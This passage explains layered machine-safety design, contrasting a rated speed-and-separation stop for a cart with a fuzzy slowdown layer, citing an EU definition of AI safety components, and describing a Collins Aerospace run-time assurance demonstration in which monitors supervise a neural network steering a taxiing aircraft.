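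This works only if the rated layer does not rely on the graded one. Suppose a designer shortens the rated threshold from 81 cm to 19 cm because the fuzzy rules always slow the cart to 0.5 m/s near the line. If the fuzzy layer then fails and the cart arrives at 2 m/s, it crosses the line at about 1.8 m/s, even with an accurate sensor. The shorter threshold makes the fuzzy layer part of the safety function, so that layer needs a rating too.

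The limit curve avoids this because the rated monitor measures the cart's speed itself. It can let a slow cart approach to 19 cm and still stop a fast one at 81 cm. Slowing down early therefore lets the cart get closer, but safety does not depend on the layer that slows it.

EU law makes a similar distinction for AI components. Under Regulation 2026/1744, performance optimisation or convenience alone does not count as a safety function. But the amended definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also covers any component whose failure endangers people. A layer labelled a comfort feature is therefore still a safety component if, when it fails, the stop behind it acts too late to protect people.

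*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. A safety layer could order the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. It estimated how far the aircraft was from the centreline using satellite positioning, conventional image processing or inertial sensors, whichever was most reliable at the time.

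The slow command was meant to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. It shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and monitors time to improve their estimates. To provoke errors, the engineers trained a network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no figures for how many stops the slow command avoided.

The demonstration supports the idea of an intermediate response, but it differs slightly from the usual arrangement because the slow command was a single step with no fuzzy rules and came from the same safety layer as the halt. No published account seems to describe a commercial machine with a fuzzy layer inside a rated stop. The Italian fuzzy system for robot arms did not progress beyond its dry run in the aircraft factory cell.
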